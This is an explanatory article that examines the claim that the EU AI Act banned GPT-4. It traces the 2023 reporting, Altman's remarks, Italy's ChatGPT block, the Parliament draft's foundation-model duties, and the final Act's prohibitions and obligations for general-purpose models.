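# Did the EU AI Act Ban GPT-4 and Other Frontier Models?

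## What was said in May 2023 about the AI Act and GPT-4

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. The belief that it bans GPT-4 and other frontier models dates from the spring of 2023, when the Act was still a draft and had no legal force. GPT-4 is a language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, and "frontier models" is an everyday name for the most capable models of their time.

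### How the draft came to cover models like GPT-4

An EU law normally starts as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each work out their own amendments. The two must then agree on a single text, which they negotiate with the Commission in talks known as trilogues. Until those talks end, several versions of the law are in circulation, so a statement that is true of one version can be false of another.

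The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Act's principle as regulating uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. A program that screens job applicants would face strict duties, unlike a spam filter. The Commission wanted to forbid some uses, such as social scoring. It classed others as "high-risk", which meant companies could sell such systems if they met a list of requirements. Chatbots fell into a lower class with light transparency rules.

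A model that can do thousands of jobs has no obvious place in a scheme like this. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2023) called the omission "a significant hole" and said it was discovered after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Uuk, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that lobbied on this point, says it was discovered earlier. The institute and others raised it in a public consultation in August 2021, the Slovenian presidency of the Council suggested treating general-purpose systems separately that November, and by late 2022 the member states had agreed that providers of these systems should have some obligations. On this account, ChatGPT only made it impossible for politicians to ignore a gap that was already known.

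Parliament had not yet fixed its position when ChatGPT appeared, so its members could still write new rules, and some of their early ideas were strict. Biometric Update reported that on 14 March 2023 lawmakers proposed an amendment that would have held providers of general-purpose AI to standards designed for high-risk uses. Some members at first wanted to ban training generative models on copyrighted material, according to a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, *ChatGPT maker’s threat to quit EU draws lawmaker backlash* (2023). They gave that up in favour of disclosure.

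On 11 May, two parliamentary committees voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, to adopt a separate set of duties for "foundation models", the draft's term for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks. The European Parliament's *AI Act* press release gave GPT as an example of a model that would have to meet transparency requirements. It listed the practices to be prohibited separately, and these were uses such as predictive policing. On the day of the vote, Wodecki (2023) reported in *EU AI Act Passes Key Vote, Adds Rules for Foundation Models* that GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 would face extra transparency duties. The text was a negotiating position, and the full Parliament still had to vote on it before the trilogues could begin, as Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, explained.

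### The Technomancers post

On Saturday 13 May, two days after the vote, the website Technomancers.ai published *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023). According to its first sentence, the amended Act "would ban American companies" such as OpenAI, Amazon, Google and IBM from offering their generative models through an API. An API (application programming interface) lets one company's software send requests to a model running on another company's computers and receive the answers. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI could leave EU over proposed AI law* (2023) noted that OpenAI sold GPT-4 to businesses this way. A ban on API access would therefore have cut European software companies off from GPT-4.

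The next paragraph of the post makes a weaker claim, since it describes a licensing requirement rather than a ban. In this version, making a model available without first passing "extensive, and expensive, licensing" would carry a fine of €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Open-source developers would also be liable, as would GitHub, where many of them publish their code.

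The author used an argument about customers to get from the licence to the ban. On the author's reading of the draft, a startup that used an API to get a model to do something new would have to have the new function certified, and the model's provider would have to hand over confidential technical information to make this possible. The author concluded that startups and tinkerers were "essentially banned from using an API". This is a prediction about what small firms and their suppliers could bear, and it rests on a contested reading of the draft. In the opening sentence, the author omits "essentially" and applies the ban to the large American provider instead of the small customer.

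People shared the article's opening sentence. Digital Scholarship quoted it without comment, and somebody forwarded it to a mailing list of internet engineers. *Brutal AI regulations*, an issue of The Neuron's daily AI newsletter, listed the proposal to ban API access among the day's top items. Its writers had spent Monday night on the 144-page text, but they explained only further down that the ban would apply to anyone who had not gone through licensing. Detlaf (2023) reposted the article on 26 May in *EU AI Act to Target US Open Source Software*, with a link that carried the byline Delos Prime.

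The wording hardened as it travelled. A rewrite on an anonymous blog, *EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* (2023), has the same title as the original, but in its first line the Act "would ban generative AI models from US companies". The phrase about API access has dropped out, and with it the difference between closing a sales channel and outlawing a product. (The licences do turn up again in the following sentence.)

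Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, published the longest extract in *AI #12*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, and told readers that the draft would "de facto ban API access and open source models". The same issue quoted the investor Paul Graham, who called the draft regulations "unbelievably stupid" and said a European founder might do well to move elsewhere in advance. By the middle of May, the claim of a ban had reached people who build and fund software, usually with a qualifier such as "de facto" or "unless licensed" below the headline.

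### Altman in London

On 16 May, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license the most powerful AI systems. On 24 May, while he was touring European capitals, reporters asked him about the AI Act on the sidelines of his talk at University College London.

*OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns* (Perrigo, 2023), published in TIME, gives the fullest record of Altman's answer. "We're gonna try to comply," he said. He had met EU regulators on his tour, and OpenAI had many criticisms of the draft's wording, chiefly of its "high risk" category. Perrigo explained that the wording might put ChatGPT and GPT-4 in that category, which would bring additional safety requirements; OpenAI had previously argued that its general-purpose systems were not inherently high-risk. Altman then said, in the remark that made the news, "If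 we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating". He added that the company would try, but that there were technical limits to what was possible. He also called the law "not inherently flawed", but said its details mattered a great deal.

His complaint about the high-risk label fits the March amendment better than the text the committees had adopted on 11 May, which set separate duties for foundation models. He may have been working from an older draft, or expecting some particular use of ChatGPT to still be classed as high-risk. He clearly regarded the text as open to change. He told Reuters (2023) that the current draft "would be over-regulating" but that he had heard it was going to be pulled back, and The Decoder's *OpenAI has "no plans" to withdraw from EU, says Sam Altman* (2023) reported his suggestion that lawmakers could alter the definition of general-purpose AI.

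The first headlines more or less kept Altman's remark conditional. TIME said OpenAI "could quit" Europe, and Reuters said it may leave "if regulations bite". Both headlines left out Altman's promise to try to comply, though both reports gave it prominently in the text. Quartz was blunter, opening with the line that Altman "wants no business with" an EU whose laws are too overbearing. By 26 May, Reuters was calling the remark a threat, and an AFP report carried that day by Malay Mail said OpenAI might cease operating if the EU "pushed ahead with" the Act. This opening paraphrase made departure depend on whether the law went through at all, rather than on whether OpenAI could comply with it, although AFP quoted Altman's actual words lower down.

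European politicians responded to the threat. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible for the internal market, had seen a similar quotation in the Financial Times, and on 25 May he tweeted that there was "no point in attempting blackmail" by claiming that Europe was holding up the rollout of generative AI. The second half of his tweet, printed in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says OpenAI has no plans to leave the EU* (2023), offered companies help preparing for the Act before it applied, through a voluntary "AI Pact". Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading Parliament's work on the Act, said he did not expect it to be diluted and invited Altman to put his concerns to lawmakers in person. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Altman had cancelled a planned visit to Brussels that week.

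Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch member of the European Parliament who had worked on the draft, also spoke of blackmail, but her reply was more substantive than Breton's. She told Reuters that if OpenAI could not meet basic requirements on data governance, transparency, safety and security, "their systems aren't fit for the European market". Neither she nor Altman described a ban on GPT-4. Both assumed that a company unable to comply would have to stay out of Europe, but they disagreed about whether the requirements were reasonable.

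On Friday 26 May Altman tweeted that OpenAI was excited to continue operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) called this a U-turn. TheWrap's *OpenAI CEO Backtracks on Talk of Abandoning Europe* had a similar headline, but the article noted that his remarks in London had never announced a plan to leave. The Decoder wrote that he had been "stating the obvious", since no company expects to operate where it cannot obey the law. On the wording alone, that is the better reading. But Altman made the remarks while lobbying heads of government to change the draft, so it is understandable that people in Brussels heard pressure. The Japan Times (2023) reported in early July that he and Breton had since met in person.

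### Italy's block of ChatGPT

One EU country, Italy, had banned ChatGPT before May 2023. On 30 March 2023, its data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, and OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from the country. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) describes the decision.

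The legal basis was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. DataGuidance's *Italy* lists the articles that the Garante believed OpenAI had violated. They cover the principles and legal grounds for using personal data, children's consent, what a company must tell people whose data it collects, and the duty to build privacy protection into a product, but not how capable a model is.

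In *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, Italy's Garante per la protezione dei dati personali gave OpenAI until the end of the month to meet a set of conditions. It also wanted a campaign on radio, television, newspapers and online to tell Italians how OpenAI used their data for training. OpenAI made changes, including a form for requesting the removal of personal information, and access returned in late April after a block of about four weeks.

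Italy's block on ChatGPT ended before the committees voted on the AI Act, and it would have been lawful without the Act. But the press often mentioned the two together. Quartz brought up Italy's ban in the middle of its account of Altman and the draft. A report by the news site Sifted, excerpted in Practice Source's *EU's new AI law could decimate generative AI on the continent*, moved from founders' fears about the Act to the Italian order within a few lines. A hurried reader could easily conclude that Europe had banned ChatGPT under its new AI law.

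### Prohibition, impossible demands and withdrawal

The people quoted in May 2023 were making three different claims. The first is that the Act would prohibit models like GPT-4, making it unlawful to offer them in the EU whatever the provider did. The second is that the Act would allow them, but on conditions no provider could meet. The third is that a company might leave because it judged that compliance would cost more than the European market was worth. Europeans end up without GPT-4 in each case, which is presumably why the claims are confused with one another. But they need different evidence. One can check the first by reading the law, while the second is partly a question of engineering and the third concerns a business decision.

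The Technomancers post and the copies of it claimed an outright prohibition in their first sentence. Those widely shared lines name companies but don't mention GPT-4, so readers had to infer that the EU was banning GPT-4. Nobody seems to have measured how many made that inference. The posts show that the idea was circulating, but not how widely people believed it.

Writers who named GPT-4 were mostly concerned about something other than a ban. The Neuron worried about "reduced access" to technology like it. Founders interviewed by Sifted complained of red tape for all large language models, even those with no sensitive use. The clearest claim that the demands were impossible to meet came from thezvi, who thought the liabilities were so broad that a large company's lawyers would probably never accept that a model as capable as GPT-4 met the requirements. This comes close to predicting that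 companies would withdraw their models on legal advice.

Altman said that OpenAI would leave the EU if the requirements proved technically impossible to meet. He did not say that they were impossible, and two days later he said that OpenAI had no plans to leave. Nils Rauer, a technology lawyer at Pinsent Masons, told Reuters that a departure was unlikely in any case, given the EU's market of nearly 500 million people.

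The most definite forecast that GPT-4 itself would be banned came from Bjarnason's *The truth about the EU AI Act and foundation models*. The essay rejected claims that the draft banned open-source models, the hosting of code, API access or fine-tuning, but predicted that most existing proprietary models, such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM, "would end up getting banned in the EU". The obstacle was the duty to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. Bjarnason thought it highly likely that Google and Microsoft, OpenAI's backer, had enough documentation to produce one, but argued that they did not want to publish it because it would invite lawsuits from large copyright holders.

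## Would the 2023 draft have kept GPT-4 out of Europe?

The full Parliament adopted its version of the AI Act on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*. This is the fairest version for testing the ban claim, because its central provision on foundation models, Article 28b, was almost unchanged from the May committee text. If it had become law as written, OpenAI could not lawfully have kept selling GPT-4 in Europe exactly as it did that June. OpenAI could probably have made the model comply, but it would have had to give up a good deal of secrecy.

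### The duties in Article 28b

The European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) contains the article in full. The article's first paragraph is the closest the draft comes to banning models. Before putting a foundation model on the market, a provider had to make sure it met all the article's requirements. This applied whether the provider sold the model on its own, built it into a product, ran it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence.

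The draft placed seven duties on the provider of every foundation model. The provider had to show that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove. It could train only on datasets subject to "appropriate data governance measures", which meant examining the sources for suitability and bias. The model had to reach "appropriate levels" of performance, predictability, interpretability (how well people can understand why it gives an answer), corrigibility (how easily people can correct it), safety and cybersecurity.

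The other four were more administrative. The provider had to follow energy-saving standards once they were published, and make the model's energy use measurable. It had to write technical documentation for the companies building on the model and keep it available to the authorities for ten years. It also had to run a quality management system and register the model in a public EU database. The database entry had to describe the data sources, the computing power and training time, the test results, and any remaining risks and why the provider could not reduce them.

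Makers of generative models also had to tell users they were dealing with an AI, build in safeguards against illegal output, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the copyrighted material used in training.

### The case that GPT-4 would have failed

The best argument that the draft would have banned GPT-4 in practice is based on OpenAI's technical report on the model. As Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?*, OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for not disclosing the model's size, its hardware, the computing power used in training or how the company had put the dataset together. The draft required providers to supply several of these facts to register a model. A provider that withheld them could not have registered the model, and so could not have marketed it.

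Some of the duties also concerned how a company had built its model, and a company could not always meet those by writing documents afterwards. OpenAI could have written a missing summary in a few weeks. But if it had not examined its datasets for bias before training, it would have had to persuade a regulator that a later check was good enough or train the model again. Outsiders could not know whether OpenAI had done this check before training.

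The draft also required an "appropriate" level of interpretability. Nobody in 2023 could explain in any detail how a model of GPT-4's size arrived at its answers, so a strict official might have concluded that no such model met the requirement. That conclusion would have been contestable, because Parliament also wrote that providers should meet the duties in light of "the generally acknowledged state of the art", which ties the standard to what competent developers can do. It would also have fit poorly with an article that sets out how to register such models. The requirement would still have been uncertain until technical standards appeared, and a cautious company might have waited for them.

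The draft also required any national authority that found an AI system in breach to order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most fifteen working days. Parliament's text applied that power to "AI systems", which would include ChatGPT, and also extended the EU's general market surveillance rules to foundation models.

### The Technomancers claims against the text

Article 28b did not set up a licensing system, in which an authority must approve a product before it goes on sale. Providers would have assessed their own models and entered them in the database without an official's approval. Parliament gave its reasons in a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of an EU law): expertise in assessing foundation models was lacking, and methods for outside audits were "still under development". The Technomancers post was right that companies would have had to meet conditions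 before release, and that this would cost money. But the draft was further from licensing than the scheme Altman recommended to the US Senate three days after the post appeared.

The claim about API access is weaker. Article 28b covered models offered "as a service", and another recital, which mentioned APIs by name, said the provider should keep cooperating with its business customers for as long as it ran the service, unless it gave them enough information, or restricted the service enough, for them to comply without help. This would have burdened companies that sold access to their models, but it presupposes that they were allowed to sell it.

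The post's warning about confidential information had some basis. If a customer built GPT-4 directly into a high-risk system, such as one for screening job applicants, OpenAI would have had to give that customer documentation, technical access or other assistance, though a separate clause protected trade secrets. This duty depended on high-risk use, not on novelty, so it would not normally have applied when a startup used GPT-4 to summarise meetings.

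GitHub would have faced less legal risk than the post suggested. The duties in Article 28b fell on a model's provider, and the draft kept the existing EU rules on hosts, under which a website is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about. GitHub might still have had to take down an unlawful model after a warning. The essay that had forecast a ban on GPT-4 made the point about hosts in May 2023, and its author guessed that the mistake came from Parliament's exemption for open-source components, which ends with the words "This exemption shall not apply to foundation models". Someone reading quickly could think that this sentence cancelled all the neighbouring clauses, including the one on hosts. But that reading would also cancel clauses protecting consumers and workers, which Parliament can hardly have intended.

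*EU AI Act To Target US Open Source Software* was partly right about open-source models. It said the draft denied open-source generative systems a safe harbour, and the draft's open-source exemption did leave out foundation models. A volunteer group releasing one in Europe would have owed the same documentation as Google, a heavy demand that might have led some small groups to give up. The draft would still have allowed release on that condition, and research and testing before release would have remained outside the law.

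Critics that month also claimed that the draft banned fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further for a particular purpose. The essay replied that a firm fine-tuning a compliant model would "probably be fine". That is a little too generous, because two rules could have given such a firm extra duties, though neither prohibited fine-tuning. Parliament applied the three generative duties to anyone who specialised a foundation model into a generative system, so a firm that turned one into a writing tool could have had to provide a copyright summary too. A firm whose changes made a system high-risk would have had to meet the high-risk requirements.

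The post gives the fines as €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, but the text that Parliament adopted set the maximum for foundation models at €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever was higher. The percentage would therefore have applied to companies with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission had proposed the post's figures in 2021 for breaches of most of the Act's requirements, and Parliament kept them for breaches of the data and transparency rules on high-risk systems. Parliament reserved its highest fines, €40 million or 7%, for prohibited practices such as social scoring. If it had meant to outlaw foundation models, it would have been odd to put them two bands lower.

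### Altman's objection and what OpenAI had asked for

Parliament's text contradicts Altman's complaint about the high-risk category. In the recital that introduces the duties for foundation models, Parliament wrote that these duties "do not amount to considering foundation models as high risk AI systems".

The Council also brought its own version to the trilogues, approved in December 2022, which came much closer than Parliament's draft to what Altman feared. Under the Council's text, a general-purpose system that customers might use for a high-risk purpose would have had to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, after the Commission had adapted them in further legislation. GPT-4 fits that description. A provider could have avoided these requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no good reason to expect misuse. But a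 company hoping to sell to employers, schools and hospitals might not have wanted to do that. Altman was lobbying the governments whose ministers had agreed this text, so his complaint made more sense than Parliament's draft alone suggests. Even so, the Council's text would have imposed requirements on GPT-4 rather than banning it.

OpenAI had been making the same complaint in private for nearly a year. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published a seven-page paper that the company had sent to Commission and Council officials in September 2022. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of GPT-4's predecessor, though it accepted that customers could put the model to high-risk uses. It worried that the proposed wording might cover all its general-purpose systems by default.

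OpenAI also made narrower requests in the paper. One proposed amendment would have made a system high-risk if it generated text or images that people could mistake for authentic human work. OpenAI wanted this dropped, arguing that a duty to label such content was enough. It also asked to be able to update its models quickly for safety reasons without first going through a possibly lengthy assessment. Finally, it requested exceptions for modest uses in sensitive fields, such as drafting a job description or writing exam questions for a teacher to check.

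OpenAI got much of this. Parliament left out the amendment on human-looking content. It also replaced the stricter classification that OpenAI had lobbied against with a separate category for foundation models, which a spokesperson told Perrigo the company had supported. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group, said, "They got what they asked for." This makes it hard to argue that OpenAI considered Parliament's draft unworkable, though Altman's remarks in May suggest that the company was not content with every duty attached to the new category.

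### The Stanford compliance test

The day after Parliament's vote, Bommasani and three colleagues at Stanford University published the only systematic attempt from that time to measure how far existing models fell short of the draft. They found 22 requirements for providers of foundation models and picked the 12 that outsiders could assess from public information. Three concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment. They wrote a scale from 0 to 4 for each, so the highest possible total was 48.

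They then graded the leading models of ten providers. The two lead authors scored everything separately before the whole team settled the final marks. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.74, where 1 would be perfect. That is respectable for a judgement of this kind, but it shows only that two people applied the scales alike, and a court might have used different scales.

GPT-4 scored 25 out of 48. The best mark was 36, for BLOOM, an open model from Hugging Face and the BigScience research project, so no provider met all the requirements tested. Three providers, Anthropic, AI21 Labs and the German company Aleph Alpha, got less than a quarter of the points. The draft would therefore have caused trouble for European developers as well as American ones.

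Providers did worst on four subjects: copyrighted data, energy and computing power, the reduction of risks, and testing. None explained why it could not reduce its remaining risks, although the draft required this. Open and closed models did well in different areas. EleutherAI, a group that releases its models openly, received 19 of the 20 points for data and computing resources, while Google's closed PaLM 2 received 11 of the 12 for deployment. The open-source developers whom the Technomancers post expected the law to crush were therefore closer to compliance than OpenAI on the disclosures that OpenAI refused to make. They were further from compliance on monitoring how people used a model after its release.

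Bommasani and colleagues inferred that a single company could plausibly score in the high 30s or the 40s out of 48, and they did not conclude that the draft was unworkable. They based this on the scores that OpenAI and Hugging Face/BigScience had earned without any legal pressure. Taking the higher of the two scores on each of the 12 requirements gave a total of 42, or almost 90%.

The inference is fairly strong for GPT-4. OpenAI would have needed 17 more points to get from 25 to 42, and because of how the 42 was calculated, all of them were in areas where Hugging Face and BigScience had scored higher. A company can describe its training data and still offer its model only through an API. An open developer would find it harder to match a closed one in the areas where the closed one does better, because it has little control over where its model goes once anyone can download it. OpenAI missed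 many of the points because it wanted to keep its methods from competitors and, on copyright, to avoid lawsuits. Those are serious business reasons for not wanting to comply, but they would not have prevented OpenAI from doing so.

The argument has two limits. First, a combined score of 42 is still six points short of full marks, and a law normally requires full compliance, though the scale was the researchers' own and a regulator might have accepted less. The larger problem is that the researchers left out ten of the 22 requirements. Some of these were trivial, such as giving the provider's name, and some overlapped with others. But they also included the quality management system, the safeguards against illegal output and the "appropriate levels" of interpretability, safety and other properties. The researchers acknowledged in a footnote that the omitted requirements included some of the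 most substantive, and that their scores therefore understated the difficulty of complying with all 22. If engineers in 2023 could not have met some part of Article 28b, it was probably among the omitted requirements, so the study cannot establish whether full compliance was possible.

The scores also do not show that any company had broken the law, because the Act was still a draft. The Commission's proposal would have given companies two years to prepare between the Act's entry into force and its general application. The score of 25 in June 2023 reflects what OpenAI had chosen to publish when the Act did not yet require it to publish anything. The score is good evidence that GPT-4's documentation would have had to change, but it does little to show that Europeans would have lost access to the model.

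## What the final Act prohibits and what it requires of frontier models

### How the draft became law

Models like GPT-4 were among the most contentious subjects of the trilogues. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes how several governments, including those of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, challenged Parliament's approach in the autumn of 2023. In May, the complaint had been that the EU was going after American firms, but the French and German governments were worried about their own. According to *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023), they feared that too much regulation of general-purpose AI would kill off European competitors such as Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha.

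The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December 2023. Parliament's draft had put the same duties on every provider of a foundation model. The deal instead created two tiers, with modest duties for all providers and heavier ones for those with the most capable models. It also replaced the term "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", which plainly includes GPT-4. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many different products.

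Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024, by 523 votes to 46 with 49 abstentions, and the Council followed on 21 May. The rules apply in stages:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Two further prohibitions, on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material |
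| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |

During the first year that the duties on general-purpose models applied, the Commission could not yet punish anyone for ignoring them.

### The practices that Article 5 forbids

Article 5 contains the Act's outright prohibitions. There were eight at first, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain at length, and an amendment in 2026 added two more. The ten prohibited practices are:

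- manipulating people through subliminal or deceptive techniques, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm
- exploiting someone's age, disability or social or economic situation to the same effect
- social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated part of a person's life
- predicting that a person will commit a crime purely from profiling or personality traits
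- building facial recognition databases by scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons
- sorting individuals by their biometric data to infer such things as race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places, with exceptions for missing people, imminent threats and suspects in serious crimes
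- generating realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's consent
- generating child sexual abuse material

Every entry describes something people do with AI, or a system that does it. None mentions a model's size, the computing power behind it or its general ability. The article covers AI "systems", which are usable products such as ChatGPT, while a separate chapter of the Act covers "models" such as GPT-4.

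Article 5 still matters to makers of general-purpose products. Under the European Commission's guidelines, they should not market a system that is reasonably likely to behave, or be used by customers, in a prohibited way. For example, the Commission expects a chatbot's provider to use safer design, technical safeguards and restrictions on use to prevent the chatbot from manipulating and deceiving users to the point of significant harm. The Commission is more lenient about emotion recognition, because a provider often cannot know whether a customer is using the feature in an office or a clinic. The provider can forbid unlawful use of the feature in its terms, and should act if it learns of misuse. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the article more strictly. Even on the Commission's reading, a badly designed chatbot could break the law, but the provider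 could fix this without making the underlying model less capable.

The two prohibitions added in 2026 come closest to a rule about what a system can do. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law amending the AI Act, introduced them in response to the spread of "nudification" apps, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. They apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026).

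A provider can break the new rules in two ways. The first is to market a system intended for making such material. The second is to market a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards when its "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make the material a foreseeable and reproducible outcome (amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Capability therefore now matters under Article 5, but only when adequate safeguards are missing. A general image generator can stay on the market if its provider trains it to refuse such requests, filters its output and corrects misuse that comes to light.

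The European Parliament and Council added in a recital that the prohibition should not stop providers from developing the ability to generate images. It is less clear how the prohibition applies to image models that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards and the provider cannot stop them. The recital says only that corrective measures must be reasonable given how the provider released the system, for example as open source. GPT-4 produces text, so these two prohibitions barely apply to it.

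### What every provider must do

The duties that apply to GPT-4 are in a different chapter. The European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the official text, lists four main duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. The provider must write technical documentation covering the model's training, testing and test results, and give it to the authorities on request. It must tell companies that build on the model enough for them to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting copyright holders who have opted out of data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, following a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

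A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU before putting a model on the market. OpenAI could not avoid these obligations by offering Europeans only ChatGPT and not GPT-4 itself. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a provider that builds a model into its own product and markets the product is generally also marketing the model.

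The final Act exempts open-source developers from some requirements. The June 2023 draft gave foundation models no such exemption. A developer that releases a model under a free licence, with its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and basic technical information, does not have to write the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative. It must still provide the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption does not apply to models in the upper tier.

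*Foundation Models under the EU AI Act*, published by Bommasani, Hau and colleagues on the day the Act entered into force, counts 25 requirements for general-purpose models across both tiers. Most are disclosures, which require the provider to give information to somebody. The rest are what the paper calls substantive requirements, which oblige the provider to take a particular action. Only one of these, the copyright requirement, applies to closed models in the lower tier.

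The number is a poor guide to the burden, because a single duty to reduce risks can take more work than a dozen forms. Who receives the information matters more. Bommasani and colleagues found that only one of the disclosures specific to general-purpose models, the training summary, goes to the public. The others go to governments, to companies building on the model, or often to both. Parliament's draft had relied much more on public disclosure. Under the final Act, OpenAI can give the facts it withheld about GPT-4 to officials who must keep trade secrets confidential. Articles 53 and 55 also have no equivalent of the draft's interpretability requirement.

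### The upper tier and the 10^25 threshold

The Act sets additional duties for an upper tier of more capable models. A model belongs to this tier if it poses "systemic risk", a legal term for dangers specific to the most capable models, such as effects on public health or security that could spread widely through the many products built on them. Systemic risk is separate from the "high-risk" category that worried Altman.

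A model enters the upper tier automatically if it has "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model that it considers equivalent, based on criteria such as its number of business users. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. The Commission can change this threshold as technology develops.

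Deutsch, whose report for Bloomberg also ran in Fortune, gave the threshold as 10 trillion trillion operations "per second". The number is right, but "per second" is wrong because the European Commission's *Article 51* refers to the "cumulative amount of computation" used in training, which is a total. A top AI chip of 2023 could perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 10,000 of them at full speed would have reached 10^25 operations in under twelve days. (Real training runs take longer because the chips never work at full speed throughout.) Performing 10^25 operations every second would have required ten billion of these chips, so no model would have been in the upper tier if the threshold had been a rate.

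A provider whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, or within two weeks of learning that the model is going to cross it. It does not have to wait for permission. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives the four further duties that follow. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
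- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against cyberattack

These duties are more demanding than the paperwork required in the lower tier, and they are vague in places. Nobody can say in advance exactly how much a provider must reduce a systemic risk, or what level of cybersecurity is "adequate" for a model that foreign governments might want to steal. A provider could fail to meet these duties, but each one governs how it looks after a very capable model it is selling, and would make no sense if the law forbade selling one.

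### Working GPT-4 through the rules

OpenAI kept GPT-4's training computation secret, so outsiders have had to estimate it. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, Bommasani and colleagues listed eight models from seven developers that had reached 10^25 by August 2024, including GPT-4. Eight months earlier, experts had told Bloomberg that GPT-4 was the only model that would automatically qualify. The list also included Mistral Large. At the time of the December deal, Spain's secretary of state Carme Artigas had said that Mistral would probably escape the general-purpose rules for the time being because it was still in its research phase.

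If the estimate is right, the law presumes that GPT-4 has high-impact capabilities and puts it in the upper tier. OpenAI would then have to meet the four basic duties, notify the Commission, and meet the four duties for systemic risk. Article 52 lets a provider submit evidence with its notification that a model over the threshold exceptionally poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the evidence has to concern the model's capabilities. This argument would have had no chance in 2023, when GPT-4 was the most advanced model. By late 2026 it would have a fairly good chance, because the legal definition compares a model with the best of its time and GPT-4 is now several generations behind. If the Commission found the evidence insufficient, GPT-4 would stay in the upper tier.

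OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, before the duties began on 2 August 2025, so it has until 2 August 2027 to comply, more than four years after the model's release. If OpenAI retires GPT-4 before that date, it will never have to meet the duties for that model. Companies get no such grace period for models they have released since August 2025.

### The Code of Practice

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 are short and general, so a company could not tell from them how many tests to run or what to write down. The Act left those details to a Code of Practice, which providers can follow voluntarily to show that they comply. Nearly a thousand stakeholders took part in drafting it, according to Uuk. The Act required the code by 2 May 2025, but it came out on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties began.

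More than twenty companies have signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Meta refused, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security.

A company that refuses to sign the code still has the same duties. A provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European technical standard must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta therefore has to find its own way to meet each requirement and persuade the Commission that it is adequate, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. Signatories know what the Commission has already accepted as adequate, but signing does not guarantee that they will be found compliant, because only compliance with a European technical standard creates a legal presumption that a provider has met its duties.

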